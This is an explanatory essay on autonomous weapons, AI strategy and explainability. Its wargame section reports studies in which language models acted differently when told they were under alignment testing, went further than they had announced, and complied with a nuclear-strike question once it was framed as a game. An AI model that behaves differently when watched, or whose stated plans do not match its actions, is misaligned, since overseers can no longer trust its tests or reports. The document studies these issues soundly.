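# Must Autonomous Weapons Explain Their Strategies? Explanation, Human Control and the Laws of War

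## What does it mean for a weapon to explain its strategy?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Navies have used such weapons for decades. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) gives the US Navy's Phalanx gun as perhaps the best-known example. In service since 1980, it searches for incoming threats, tracks them and fires without input from an operator during the engagement. Its behaviour is easy to understand because guns of this kind respond mainly to the speed and heading of whatever is approaching. Newer military systems often rely on machine learning, in which software acquires its behaviour from data or repeated trials instead of following rules written by a programmer. Some of these systems can find their own way of reaching a goal, which the officers responsible for the result may not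 understand.

This is why there is demand for explainability, the capacity of a system, or of tools applied to it, to give people an understandable account of why it did or proposes something. Both the International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense treat explainability as a factor in the responsible use of military AI. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that they risk overrating it because explanations mostly help the engineers who build and repair a system and do much less for the soldiers who use it. This dispute is hard to judge partly because "explain" can mean explaining quite different decisions to quite different people.

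### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. Its definition includes weapons that an operator watches and can override. In September 2026, after years of talks, a UN group of governmental experts agreed on similar wording for lethal systems. Its text covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator, resulting in loss of life. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries supported the text. The text is not a treaty, and a treaty may be some way off. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reported that states meeting in November agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus,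 an instrument" whose legal status is unsettled.

A weapon can still fall under the UN wording when people limit what it may attack. According to a United Nations transcript of the session, the group's chair explained before the text was adopted by consensus that a system counts if people set a category of targets and the system determines which objects in that category to attack. The chair contrasted this with a group of targets that the planners have chosen themselves, such as a particular enemy formation.

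Definitions like these are broad. Lundgren and Wood (2026) note in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the usual one covers missiles that home in on radar signals, and even landmines. Some scholars prefer a more demanding definition, under which a weapon must be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood object that nobody could test such a weapon well enough to use it lawfully, so the definition alone would decide the debate in favour of a ban.

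A landmine is autonomous in the usual sense, but it has no strategy to explain. Autonomy in that sense therefore doesn't tell us whether a weapon should have to explain its strategy. That question arises from the system's latitude, meaning how much room it has to choose its means.

### Target, tactic and plan

A machine can have latitude over which target to hit, over how to hit it, and over the larger plan that the attack serves.

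Autonomous weapons usually play a limited role in choosing targets. Sari describes the common working assumption that they do not define their own target sets. Operators write a target profile, such as armoured vehicles with certain features, and the weapon compares its sensor data with that profile. In such cases, an explanation could be as simple as a list of the features that matched.

A machine has more choice in its tactics. Two systems with the same target profile might differ in their routes and timing, or in how readily they sacrifice equipment. *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (2016) gives an early warning that robots may carry out a human command in ways the commander finds counterintuitive. A robotic squad, for instance, might accept heavy danger to its own machines in order to draw fire from a concealed enemy. That tactic makes sense once someone points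 out that the robots are expendable, but others may be harder to explain.

The larger plan determines which targets matter, in what order, and for what purpose. Military staffs use the term "course of action" for a proposed plan for using forces to reach an objective. The philosopher Thomas Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, expects software to recommend courses of action at every level of command, from a single ship or battle group to a national or multinational headquarters. Soldiers often reserve the word "strategy" for the highest levels. But the problem of explanation arises at every level, so "strategy" here means any plan that a system forms to reach its goal, from a manoeuvre to a campaign.

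Software that only recommends a plan is a decision-support system, and lawyers distinguish it from a weapon because it applies no force itself. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, observed that the UN group's draft characterization of autonomous weapons would not cover such software. The distinction is sensible, but it isn't a very good guide to when people need to understand a system. A colonel who approves an attack plan without being able to follow its logic may understand less of what is about to happen than a sailor standing beside a Phalanx, an automated gun that defends ships.

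### The strategic robot problem

In *The Strategic Robot Problem*, Heather Roff (2014) asked what would happen if the machine also drew up the target list. Most of the argument about "killer robots" at the time concerned whether a machine could spare noncombatants. Roff thought that debate neglected an earlier step, how militaries choose their targets.

NATO doctrine describes a cycle in which staff select and prioritise targets, and match a response to each, to create the effects that the commander's objectives require. Suppose a bridge goes on the list because somebody judged that cutting it would starve a front of supplies, and that this would do more to win the war than leaving the bridge intact for a later advance. Choosing targets depends on a theory of victory, which is why Roff calls the ability to create target lists "inherently strategic". Roff argues that handing this ability to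 a machine undermines existing structures of command and control and makes the humans in them redundant. Roff sees this as a reason for caution on both prudential and moral grounds.

An explanation would probably solve only part of the problem. If the machine could explain why the bridge is on the list, the staff could check that reason against the commander's aims and remove the bridge if the reason failed. But the machine would still have selected the options they were reviewing, and they might never learn which alternatives it left out.

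Roff's robot is not very close to existing as a single machine. Sari expects autonomous weapons to perform only the last steps of target selection for the foreseeable future, since a deployed weapon has far less processing capacity than a headquarters. Governments have also tried to prevent such a machine through rules. In its *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft that the September 2026 report has since replaced, the UN's GGE on LAWS wanted states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention.

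But the robot need not be a single machine. Decision-support software can propose the list, a hurried staff can approve it, and an autonomous weapon can carry out the strikes. Much of Roff's problem would remain, even though no weapon had chosen its own target set. This is a good reason to accept Ekelhof's argument in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) that any analysis of human control should have military targeting practice at its core. Sari adds a complication in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an EJIL:Talk! blog post on the new UN wording. In a network of sensors, analytical software and weapons, the components used may differ from one attack to the next. It may then be unclear which of them should supply the explanation.

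### In, on and off the loop

A person is in the loop when the system needs that person's approval before each attack, and on the loop when the person watches the system and can stop it. People are off the loop when they neither approve attacks nor supervise the system during the operation. Under the US definition, a weapon with a supervisor on the loop is still autonomous, but a weapon that must wait for approval before each attack is not.

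These positions determine when an explanation could be useful. Someone in the loop can read an explanation before deciding, while someone on the loop may have a few seconds to read it. If everyone is off the loop, an explanation can only inform the decision to launch or the inquiry afterwards.

Simpson argues that keeping a person in the loop doesn't resolve the issue, because the most valuable machine plans may be the ones that look wrong. He calls this property "unpredictable brilliance", after a winning move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert commentators could not understand at the time. A commander who receives such a plan can see its risks but cannot easily see its benefits. If commanders reject every plan they can't follow, they lose the advantage they bought the system for. If they approve such plans on trust, it is unclear what their approval adds. Many participants in the debate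 want "meaningful human control", a standard under which people must keep real rather than nominal control over the use of force, and it is hard to say whether approval on trust meets that standard.

### A drone takes an unexpected route

Suppose an army sends an armed drone to destroy mobile rocket launchers in a valley. Headquarters staff have set the type of target and the search area but left the route to the drone's software, which learned to plan routes in a simulator. They all expect the drone to fly up the valley floor. Instead it climbs over the eastern ridge, drops low and crosses a village.

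Nobody can find the reason by inspecting the software, because people can see its inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other. Wood distinguishes two sources of this opacity. Sometimes a person could trace the process in principle, but it has too many interlocking parts to trace in practice. In other cases, as with deep neural networks, the method itself may put the underlying reasoning beyond human understanding.

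Now imagine a crew that has watched forty test flights. The drone crossed the ridge every time there was a radar on the valley floor, so this crew would have predicted today's route correctly without knowing why the drone flies that way. The crew has predictability, which is the degree to which people can say in advance what a system will do in given conditions. Wood holds that this may be enough for simple autonomous weapons, since a soldier who knows when a weapon will and won't work can use it responsibly without knowing why.

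Two weeks later an engineer finds the reason. In the simulator, defenders rarely fired at aircraft above houses, and the software had learned to fly where the houses were. The explanation is correct, and it comes too late to affect the flight. It is also alarming. The law of armed conflict forbids armies to use civilians as a shield for their operations, and here a machine had hit on something uncomfortably close to that without anyone intending it. Forty test flights had made the route predictable and had not brought this to light. (A plain rule against flying over villages would have prevented it, though, and whoever wrote that rule would not have needed to know what the software had learned.)

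The engineer depended on records of the drone's positions, sensor readings, software version and training data. Traceability means keeping records from which people can reconstruct a system's design, data and actions. It makes explanation easier but doesn't guarantee it. A perfect flight log would show that the drone was above the village at a given second, but not why it was there.

A supervisor might instead see the drone leave the valley and order it home, without having predicted the route or knowing the reason for it. This ability to intervene is part of governability, which means that people can keep a system to its intended function, notice when it departs from that function, and disengage it or shut it down. Governability requires, among other things, a working radio link and enough time to react.

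Suppose the drone's control screen had displayed the message "avoiding radar". The message is plausible and fits the pattern from the test flights, but it leaves out what the software had learned about houses. It would have low faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the decision. An unfaithful explanation can be worse than no explanation, because it gives the supervisor a reason to stop worrying.

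### Who wants the explanation

Lundgren and Wood endorse the view that explanations are "inherently contextual", meaning that how good an explanation is depends on who receives it and for what task. At least four people might want to know about the drone's route.

The designer wants to change the software, so a useful explanation identifies what in the training produced the preference for houses. It can be long and technical, and it can take weeks to produce. Wood sees most of the value of explainability in this use.

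A legal reviewer examines the weapon before the army adopts it. The reviewer needs to know how the drone will behave over villages, in fog, against decoys, and in conditions the testers never tried, so any single flight matters little. An explanation helps to the extent that it lets the reviewer infer how the drone will behave beyond the tests.

The commander has to decide whether to let this flight go ahead, so the explanation must arrive in time for that decision and be in the terms of the mission. A map showing the planned route and the village may be more useful than any account of how the software works.

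The investigator needs an explanation last, perhaps after a missile has hit a house. By then, its faithfulness matters far more than its speed. The investigator also has to establish what the people involved knew, so a message like "avoiding radar" becomes evidence too. It would be a false account of the drone's behavior, but it might show why the supervisor did nothing.

A claim that a weapon "is explainable" is therefore incomplete until it comes with a listener and a deadline.

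### Control and legality

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how parties to a conflict fight. Four of its requirements matter most here.

- Distinction obliges attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
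- Precautions are the steps that planners and commanders must take to spare civilians, among them doing everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective.
- A weapons review is the legal examination of a new weapon before a state adopts it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether the weapon's use would break international law "in some or all circumstances".

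None of these rules contains the word "explanation". They may still require one indirectly if a commander cannot estimate civilian harm, or a reviewer cannot predict a weapon's behaviour, without knowing why the weapon acts as it does.

The question of whether autonomous weapons must explain their strategies contains two separate questions: whether people need the explanation to control the weapon, and whether they need it to use the weapon lawfully. The answers could differ. With a restricted search area and a reliable recall button, an army might keep control of a drone without anyone knowing that it was sheltering behind a village, even though the lawfulness of the flight could depend on that fact. Alternatively, every strike in a campaign planned by a machine might pass legal scrutiny while the commanders had lost track of where the campaign was heading.

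## How do machines devise strategies, and which weapons do so now?

The drone that flew over the village learned its route in a simulator, where its designers rewarded success without specifying how to achieve it. Engineers call this reinforcement learning. It is easiest to understand through board games, because their rules are exact and the winner is clear.

### Learning to win without instruction

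*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that started with only the rules of a game. It received a reward only at the end of each game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It got no credit for capturing a queen or guarding its king, so it would learn to give up its queen if doing so led to more wins.

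AlphaZero played both sides of every training game. Its first games were close to random, because DeepMind had set the numbers in its neural network at random, but the result of each game still provided a little information. The opponent was always as strong as the program, so the games stayed hard as it improved.

For any position, the network produced a list of probabilities, p, which indicated the moves worth considering, and a single number, v, which estimated how the game would end.

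Before each move the program also searched. It simulated possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rated highly and moves that it had so far tried less often, and arrived at an improved list of probabilities, π. Training then adjusted the network to reduce this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result of the game. The first term grows when the forecast, v, is far from z. The second grows when the network's first guesses, p, differ from the search's output. The third only keeps the network's internal numbers, θ, from becoming too large. So the search improves on the network's guesses, the network learns to predict what the search would find, and the next search starts from better guesses.

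AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. Once fully trained, it played 100 games against Stockfish without losing any, although it examined only about 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

Nobody writes down a strategy during this process, and an engineer could not find one by reading the code. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* quotes one of the creators of AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero: "we have no idea what moves it will come up with".

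### Move 37

AlphaGo first learned from thousands of games between human experts and then played against versions of itself, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*. One network proposed moves and another predicted the winner. The program needed this guidance because no computer could search every possible line of play in Go. Simpson puts the number at about 10^360, compared with 10^123 for chess.

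In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, a type of move that experts thought gave away too much. Fan Hui, the European champion, was judging the match and recalled his reaction: "It's just bad; we don't know why; it's just bad." *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* describes it as looking at first like a beginner's move that would let Lee firm up the whole right side of the board. Lee took more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes to answer it.

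AlphaGo estimated that a human would play the move about once in 10,000 times. This figure came from the network trained to imitate human experts, so it measured how unusual the move was among people, not how good it was.

The search could still choose such a move. It ranked each candidate by the average value of the positions it led to, plus a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability that an expert would play the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. If an ordinary move has a P of 0.2 (an invented figure) and move 37 has a P of 0.0001, the ordinary move starts with a bonus 2,000 times larger, so the search tries it more often at first. But its bonus shrinks with each try. After 1,999 tries, it equals the bonus for an untried move 37, and the choice then depends mostly on which move leads to better positions.

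So move 37 must have had a very high value to outweigh its low probability. AlphaGo calculated a move's value partly with a network trained on self-play and partly from fast simulated games that imitated human moves. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey infers that the high value came from self-play, since the human games are very unlikely to have produced it.

The move's quality is less certain than its fame suggests. According to Simpson, later commentary treated it as the move that won the game, but *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* cites experts who thought Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards.

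### A narrow win at 90 percent

Some of AlphaGo's odd moves have a much simpler source. Its designers rewarded it for winning, regardless of the margin. Simpson imagines a choice between a 90% chance of a marginal victory and an 89% chance of a substantial one. AlphaGo would take the first. On AlphaZero's scale, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the first option is worth 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 and the second 0.89 − 0.11 = 0.78, if there are no draws.

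People tend to choose differently, because they enjoy winning by a wide margin and because they judge how safe a lead is by its size. Larger leads are usually safer, but Simpson suggests that AlphaGo could identify the positions in which they are not.

Whether designers reward the margin of victory matters little in Go, as Simpson notes, but the equivalent choice could matter a great deal in war. Suppose designers reward planning software only for destroying a radar. One plan has a 90% chance of success and loses six of eight drones, while another has an 89% chance and loses none. The software will recommend the first plan. Officers might find this baffling, but anyone who knew what the designers had rewarded could easily explain it.

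### The AlphaDogfight trials

In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended its AlphaDogfight trials by matching a program against a human fighter pilot in simulated combat. The program won 5–0. It relied heavily on head-on attacks, firing in the split second when the two aircraft flew straight at each other.

Human pilots nearly always try to get behind their opponent instead. Simpson explains that the head-on shot is so dangerous that air forces forbid it in training. It is also extremely hard to make, because the pilot is mainly trying to avoid a crash. The program would not die in a crash, and it could aim and steer at the same time.

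It is uncertain how well performance in the simulation predicts performance in actual combat, and Simpson leaves the question open. A simulated collision carries no penalty unless the designers subtract points for it, whereas an air force that loses an expensive jet in every exchange might soon reconsider the tactic.

### What makes brilliance unpredictable

The two words in Simpson's phrase "unpredictable brilliance" mean different things. Move 37 was brilliant because it helped AlphaGo win, and unpredictable because people would not have chosen it and experts watching did not see what it would achieve.

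Simpson traces this property to several causes. A program can practise far more than any person, and AlphaGo Zero, a later version, played 4.9 million games against itself. It may pursue a single objective where people balance several. It can coordinate many units faster and more precisely than a human team, as OpenAI's program did in the video game Dota 2. It is also neutral about risk, with neither a soldier's fear of death nor the boldness that elite units cultivate. Its decisions may also come from learned algorithms that nobody can inspect, and Simpson calls machine cognition "truly 'alien'" only when discussing this last cause.

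Some of these causes are easier to explain than others. A briefing officer can say that a plan looks strange because the software doesn't fear death, but may have nothing useful to say if the plan comes from a pattern that the software found in millions of simulated battles.

People also judge a strange move in hindsight, calling it brilliant if it wins and a malfunction if it loses. A commander has to decide before the outcome is known, and can see only that the move is strange.

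### Does creativity make a strategy harder to follow?

In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) go further than Simpson. Andrew Hill teaches at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair is an Army officer. They argue that the more creative and non-obvious an AI's strategic judgment is, the harder it is for commanders to understand immediately. People plan with familiar rules of thumb, they reason, while a system optimised purely for performance develops its own rules, which nobody designed for people to understand. Their examples include move 37 and AlphaStar, a DeepMind program whose strategies in the video game StarCraft II struck top players as "unimaginably unusual".

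If they are right, commanders who reject every plan they can't follow will lose the machine's best plans first.

Part of the claim is true by definition, however. A plan is non-obvious when people don't readily see why it would work, so non-obvious plans are hard to comprehend immediately. To make the claim informative, Hill and Blair would need a measure of creativity that doesn't already include human surprise, and they don't offer one. "Inversely proportional" also suggests a measured relationship, but they have only a handful of striking cases.

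Other cases fit less well. The head-on gun attack departed from human practice, but it can be explained in about two sentences. Very strong play does not always look strange, either. AlphaZero discovered each of the twelve most popular human chess openings without seeing a human game, and played them frequently in training.

Humans also make baffling moves. Lee Sedol's move 78 in the fourth game of the 2016 match also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, according to Google DeepMind, and it helped him to his only win. Hill and Blair open with a human case. In 1863 General Ulysses Grant left the Union army's supply lines behind to attack Vicksburg from the rear, and General William Sherman thought the plan reckless. But Sherman understood the plan well enough to say exactly what he thought was wrong with it, so his problem was disagreement rather than an inability to follow it.

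Time also makes a large difference, since people can apparently absorb much of what a creative machine finds once they have a few years to study it. DeepMind's Baker and Fan (2017) reported in *Innovations of AlphaGo* that players of all levels were testing new ideas inspired by the program. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared, and part of the improvement may have come from more novel moves. This doesn't prove that anyone fully grasped AlphaGo's reasons, because players can copy a move without understanding it.

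The examples therefore support a tendency. A plan from outside human experience will often be hard to judge at the moment of decision, and a commander usually has to decide at that moment. This is a real difficulty, and Hill and Blair's word "immediate" acknowledges that it concerns time. But the tendency doesn't tell anyone which creative plans will resist explanation. It also doesn't run in reverse, since a faulty sensor or a badly chosen reward can produce an incomprehensible plan with no brilliance in it. (Their remedy is to have independently built systems check one another's plans.)

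### Weapons that recognise and hit

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, warn that a system can perform some functions autonomously without being autonomous as a whole, and they ask people to specify which functions they mean. The autonomous weapons that have reportedly killed people in Ukraine appear to be an example, making one kind of decision and leaving the rest to their operators.

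The earlier case happened around mid-2024 and became public in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told *New Scientist* that his drones had killed Russian soldiers without human direction. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that hit a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* adds that the drones had no video feed or other link after launch, and that the company says it has not repeated the trial.

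People chose the area and the moment of launch, and the software chose whom to hit there. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. If that description is accurate, there was hardly any strategy to explain. The evidence is thin, though, because the account comes from the manufacturer. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) qualifies the account with "if confirmed".

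In the second case, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. Ukrainian experts examined the wreckage of this drone and others like it, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists their findings in its summary of an investigation by *The New York Times*. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six was transmitting no radio signals. Each drone contained a small Nvidia computer that cost a few hundred dollars. The computer from the drone that struck was not encrypted, so the experts could see the terrain images it used to stay on course. They also examined its code, which they said showed the kinds of targets it had been trained to recognise.

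An operator apparently programmed the drone to fly to the gas station, and the software was then supposed to pick the final target, such as a propane tank. Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* reports that the drone crashed into a wall before the software picked a target, and that its debris killed the three people. If so, even a perfect account of how the software chooses targets would not explain their deaths, which happened because the drone failed to fly around a building.

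The evidence here comes mainly from one side in the war. *New York Times* reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones with the Nvidia module inside, though their article has no picture of the remains of the drone that caused the deaths. Ukraine's former defence minister says the country is also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, and no deaths from those attacks are known. Meduza notes that both armies had previously used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to a target that an operator had already chosen.

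Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that machine-learning weapons can find and exploit opportunities that their designers did not foresee. Research on game-playing programs makes this credible for systems with enough freedom to choose how they act. The two incidents in Ukraine raise a simpler worry, that a weapon may recognise a type of object, or simply a person, and attack without anyone checking what else is there. Neither is an example of a weapon exploiting an unforeseen opportunity.

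### Fighter drones and swarms

Aircraft software has more freedom to choose tactics. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fight alongside piloted ones. On 26 October 2026, Hivemind, an AI program from Shield AI, controlled two of these jets as they performed coordinated air combat manoeuvres over a Nevada test range (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026, *FQ-44A Fury*). According to Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, the tactics were for fighting aircraft beyond visual range.

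This was a step past AlphaDogfight. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range. Fighting at longer distances depends more on sensors, timing and guesses about what the enemy knows, so plans are more complicated and easier for a supervisor to misunderstand. But a successful demonstration doesn't by itself show that the software invented its tactics rather than just carrying them out.

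In these programmes people still set the mission. In an earlier test, another of the Air Force's uncrewed jets, the YFQ-42A, flew for four hours under autonomous control, but Calibre Defence's *Anduril's YFQ-44A completes test flight with Hivemind from Shield AI* notes that the flight counted as semi-autonomous because a ground operator was involved. The US Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR (2026), reported that a fully autonomous aircraft carried out a mission beyond its remote operator's visual range. A NAVAIR team lead described this as groundwork for "allowing autonomous mission planning in the future", which suggests that people still did the planning.

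Swarms leave a little more of the decision-making to software. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* describes a test in which a single AI commanded several drones, including some it had not originally flown, and changed their formation as new information arrived. The software decided where each drone went, and no human steered any individual aircraft. An observer who can explain one drone's path may still not understand what the formation is doing.

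Small Wars Journal (2026) also reported plans for a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that would need a human only at the last step. The software would make every earlier choice about how to conduct the interception, although the battery would nominally have a person in the loop.

### Software that proposes plans

When software proposes courses of action, it determines which options the commander sees, but the commander still decides whether to adopt, modify or reject them.

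The argument goes further than the public evidence. Simpson and Hill and Blair write mostly about what such systems are likely to do, and their best examples come from games. A battlefield has no fixed board, complete rules or agreed final score. An army can't fight the same war millions of times to see which plan wins, so self-play needs a simulator, and a planning system trained in one may learn the simulator's mistakes, as the drone did with the houses. Machines may still devise brilliant plans, but these problems are a reason not to assume that a strange plan is as good as move 37 was.

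### Language models in wargames

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, devise plans differently. They learn mainly from human writing and don't need a simulated war for training, so researchers have been able to put ordinary commercial models in charge of imaginary countries.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 simulated nuclear crises with three models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described to the models in words, without numbers. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and informed only the side whose action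 it had changed.

Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full strategic war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule raised an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It won none of its four open-ended games but six of its eight games with a deadline, and its median peak of escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the design can't fully separate the effects of the two. Still, a tester who had watched only the open-ended games would have badly misjudged how this model behaves.

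The strategies were fairly familiar. Over 329 turns the models produced some 780,000 words of reasoning, much of it about credibility, resolve and closing windows of opportunity, in terms that Cold War strategists used. (Payne's prompts did mention "escalation control".) Claude tended to do what it announced when the stakes were low, but to go further than it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear. Its opponents failed to adapt, although the record of its past moves showed the pattern. A human strategist would easily understand the trick. Unlike AlphaGo, which showed observers only its moves, these models also gave written arguments for theirs. Those arguments may not be what produced the decisions, and Payne designed the experiment partly to examine whether they were.

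*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises two earlier studies that also found escalation. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, all five models tested showed initial escalation, and a 2025 study found similar results in twelve newer models. Human participants also escalated in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), choosing more severe actions in the second round of a geopolitical simulation than in the first, and they fell somewhere in the middle of the range of models.

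Instability may be the bigger obstacle to military use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites work by Shrivastava and colleagues in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just rerunning it, changed the models' decisions. During preparation for *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study took part once the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game.

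People wrote the scenarios in these studies, and in Payne's they also wrote the list of actions from which the models chose. None of the models was connected to a weapon. The results provide little evidence of how a military would use such a model with its own staff and safeguards, and newer models have since replaced those in Payne's study.

Newer language models have a related weakness. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Chupilkin varied five facts, such as the probability of success and the number of civilian victims, and collected 12,800 answers. The average rating was about 21, but it fell to about 7 when Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values.

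The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The probability of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but when it was included, civilian victims had the largest effect on 12. This was mostly because the models gave less weight to success and to public support for the war. The weight they gave to civilians didn't clearly increase overall. The task was artificial, and Chupilkin doesn't claim that any model was deceptive. But an officer who inferred a model's priorities from an announced safety test could easily be wrong about how it would weigh the same facts in a crisis.

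## Can a machine give a true account of its own strategy?

Engineers can learn a good deal about a program like AlphaZero by testing it, even though it does not explain its moves. A language model can produce fluent arguments for its moves, as Payne's did, but those arguments may omit the factors that most influenced them.

A good explanation has to be faithful to what produced the decision and simple enough to use. Getting both is hard because simplifying an explanation usually means leaving things out.

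The drone that flew over a village had learned in its simulator that gunners rarely fire at aircraft above houses. Suppose nobody knows this yet, and an engineer has an afternoon before launch to find out why the software has planned this route instead of one along the valley floor.

### Heatmaps and stand-ins

The engineer might start with a heatmap, which colours the parts of the input that most influenced the output. On the drone's digital map, it would probably highlight both the radar and the village. But it could highlight the village equally strongly whether or not the software had learned to avoid houses, and an officer who sees the heatmap may well assume that it had.

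Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) illustrates this problem with a photograph of a Siberian husky. One heatmap shows the evidence that the animal is a husky, another shows the evidence that it is a transverse flute, and the two look essentially the same. Heatmaps tend to highlight edges, and the dog's edges are in the same place for either label. So a heatmap can show which parts of an image a network uses without showing how it uses them.

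Rudin also complains that researchers usually print only the heatmap for the correct label, so readers don't see the one for a wrong label such as "flute". If an army buying target-recognition software is shown a convincing heatmap for "tank", it should also ask to see the one for "school bus".

Engineers can also build a simpler model that imitates the original by recording many of the software's decisions and fitting a short list of rules to them. The drone's forty test flights would produce only one rule, which is to cross the eastern ridge if there is a radar on the valley floor. That rule fits every flight but includes nothing about houses.

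Rudin argues that no stand-in model can be completely faithful to the original model, because then the original would be unnecessary. Even a stand-in that gives nearly the same outputs may reach them differently. Suppose software predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using only age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a stand-in could imitate the predictions fairly well by using race. A judge who read the stand-in would wrongly conclude that the software used race too.

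According to Rudin, if a stand-in agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, so nobody can trust the explanations it gives. This seems too strict, since commanders often have to act on less reliable intelligence. Where the errors occur matters more. A stand-in usually fits common situations best, because they supply most of the data. It is most likely to fail in unusual situations, which is when people most want an explanation.

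Rudin would rather build models that are simple enough to read than try to explain opaque ones. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial product that uses more than 130 factors. The same approach might suit a weapon that compares a few measured features with a target profile. But Rudin's examples come from fields like criminal justice, healthcare and electricity grids, and none involves planning against an opponent. AlphaZero became so strong at that kind of planning through self-play, which produces networks that nobody can read.

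### Rewards, counterfactuals and lines of play

Some methods suit planning software better because they deal with what the software expects to happen.

A planner often predicts a single number for each option, the total reward it can expect. If engineers prepare for it before training, the software can predict each part of the reward separately and then add them up:

Q(route) = Q(launchers) + Q(drone) + Q(time)

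Here Q stands for expected reward. Suppose the designers awarded 100 points for destroying the launchers, and deducted 50 for losing the drone and 1 for each minute of flight. With some invented forecasts, the two routes might compare like this:

| Part of the reward | Valley floor | Over the village | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers destroyed | 70% chance: +70 | 75% chance: +75 | +5 |
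| Drone lost | 40% chance: −20 | 10% chance: −5 | +15 |
| Flight time | 10 minutes: −10 | 18 minutes: −18 | −8 |
| Total | 40 | 52 | +12 |

If the software chooses the route with the higher total, the table is a faithful account of the trade-off. The drone takes the longer route mainly because the software forecasts a much lower chance of losing it. The table doesn't show where that forecast came from. It has no row for civilians because the designers never assigned them any points, and a lawyer could notice that in a minute without knowing anything about neural networks.

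This method would do little for AlphaZero, which received a single reward at the end of each game. Its table would have one row.

To produce a counterfactual explanation, the engineer changes one fact in the input and runs the software again. With the radar switched off, the drone flies up the valley floor, so the staff can truthfully report that it would have taken the valley if the radar had been off. Suppose the engineer then restores the radar and deletes the village, and the drone crosses the western ridge instead. Both counterfactuals are true, but only the one about the village would have worried anybody, and the engineer has to think of testing it. The edited map may also look like nothing in the training data, in which case the software's response may be arbitrary. Anyone with access to the software can check a counterfactual, which is the method's great advantage.

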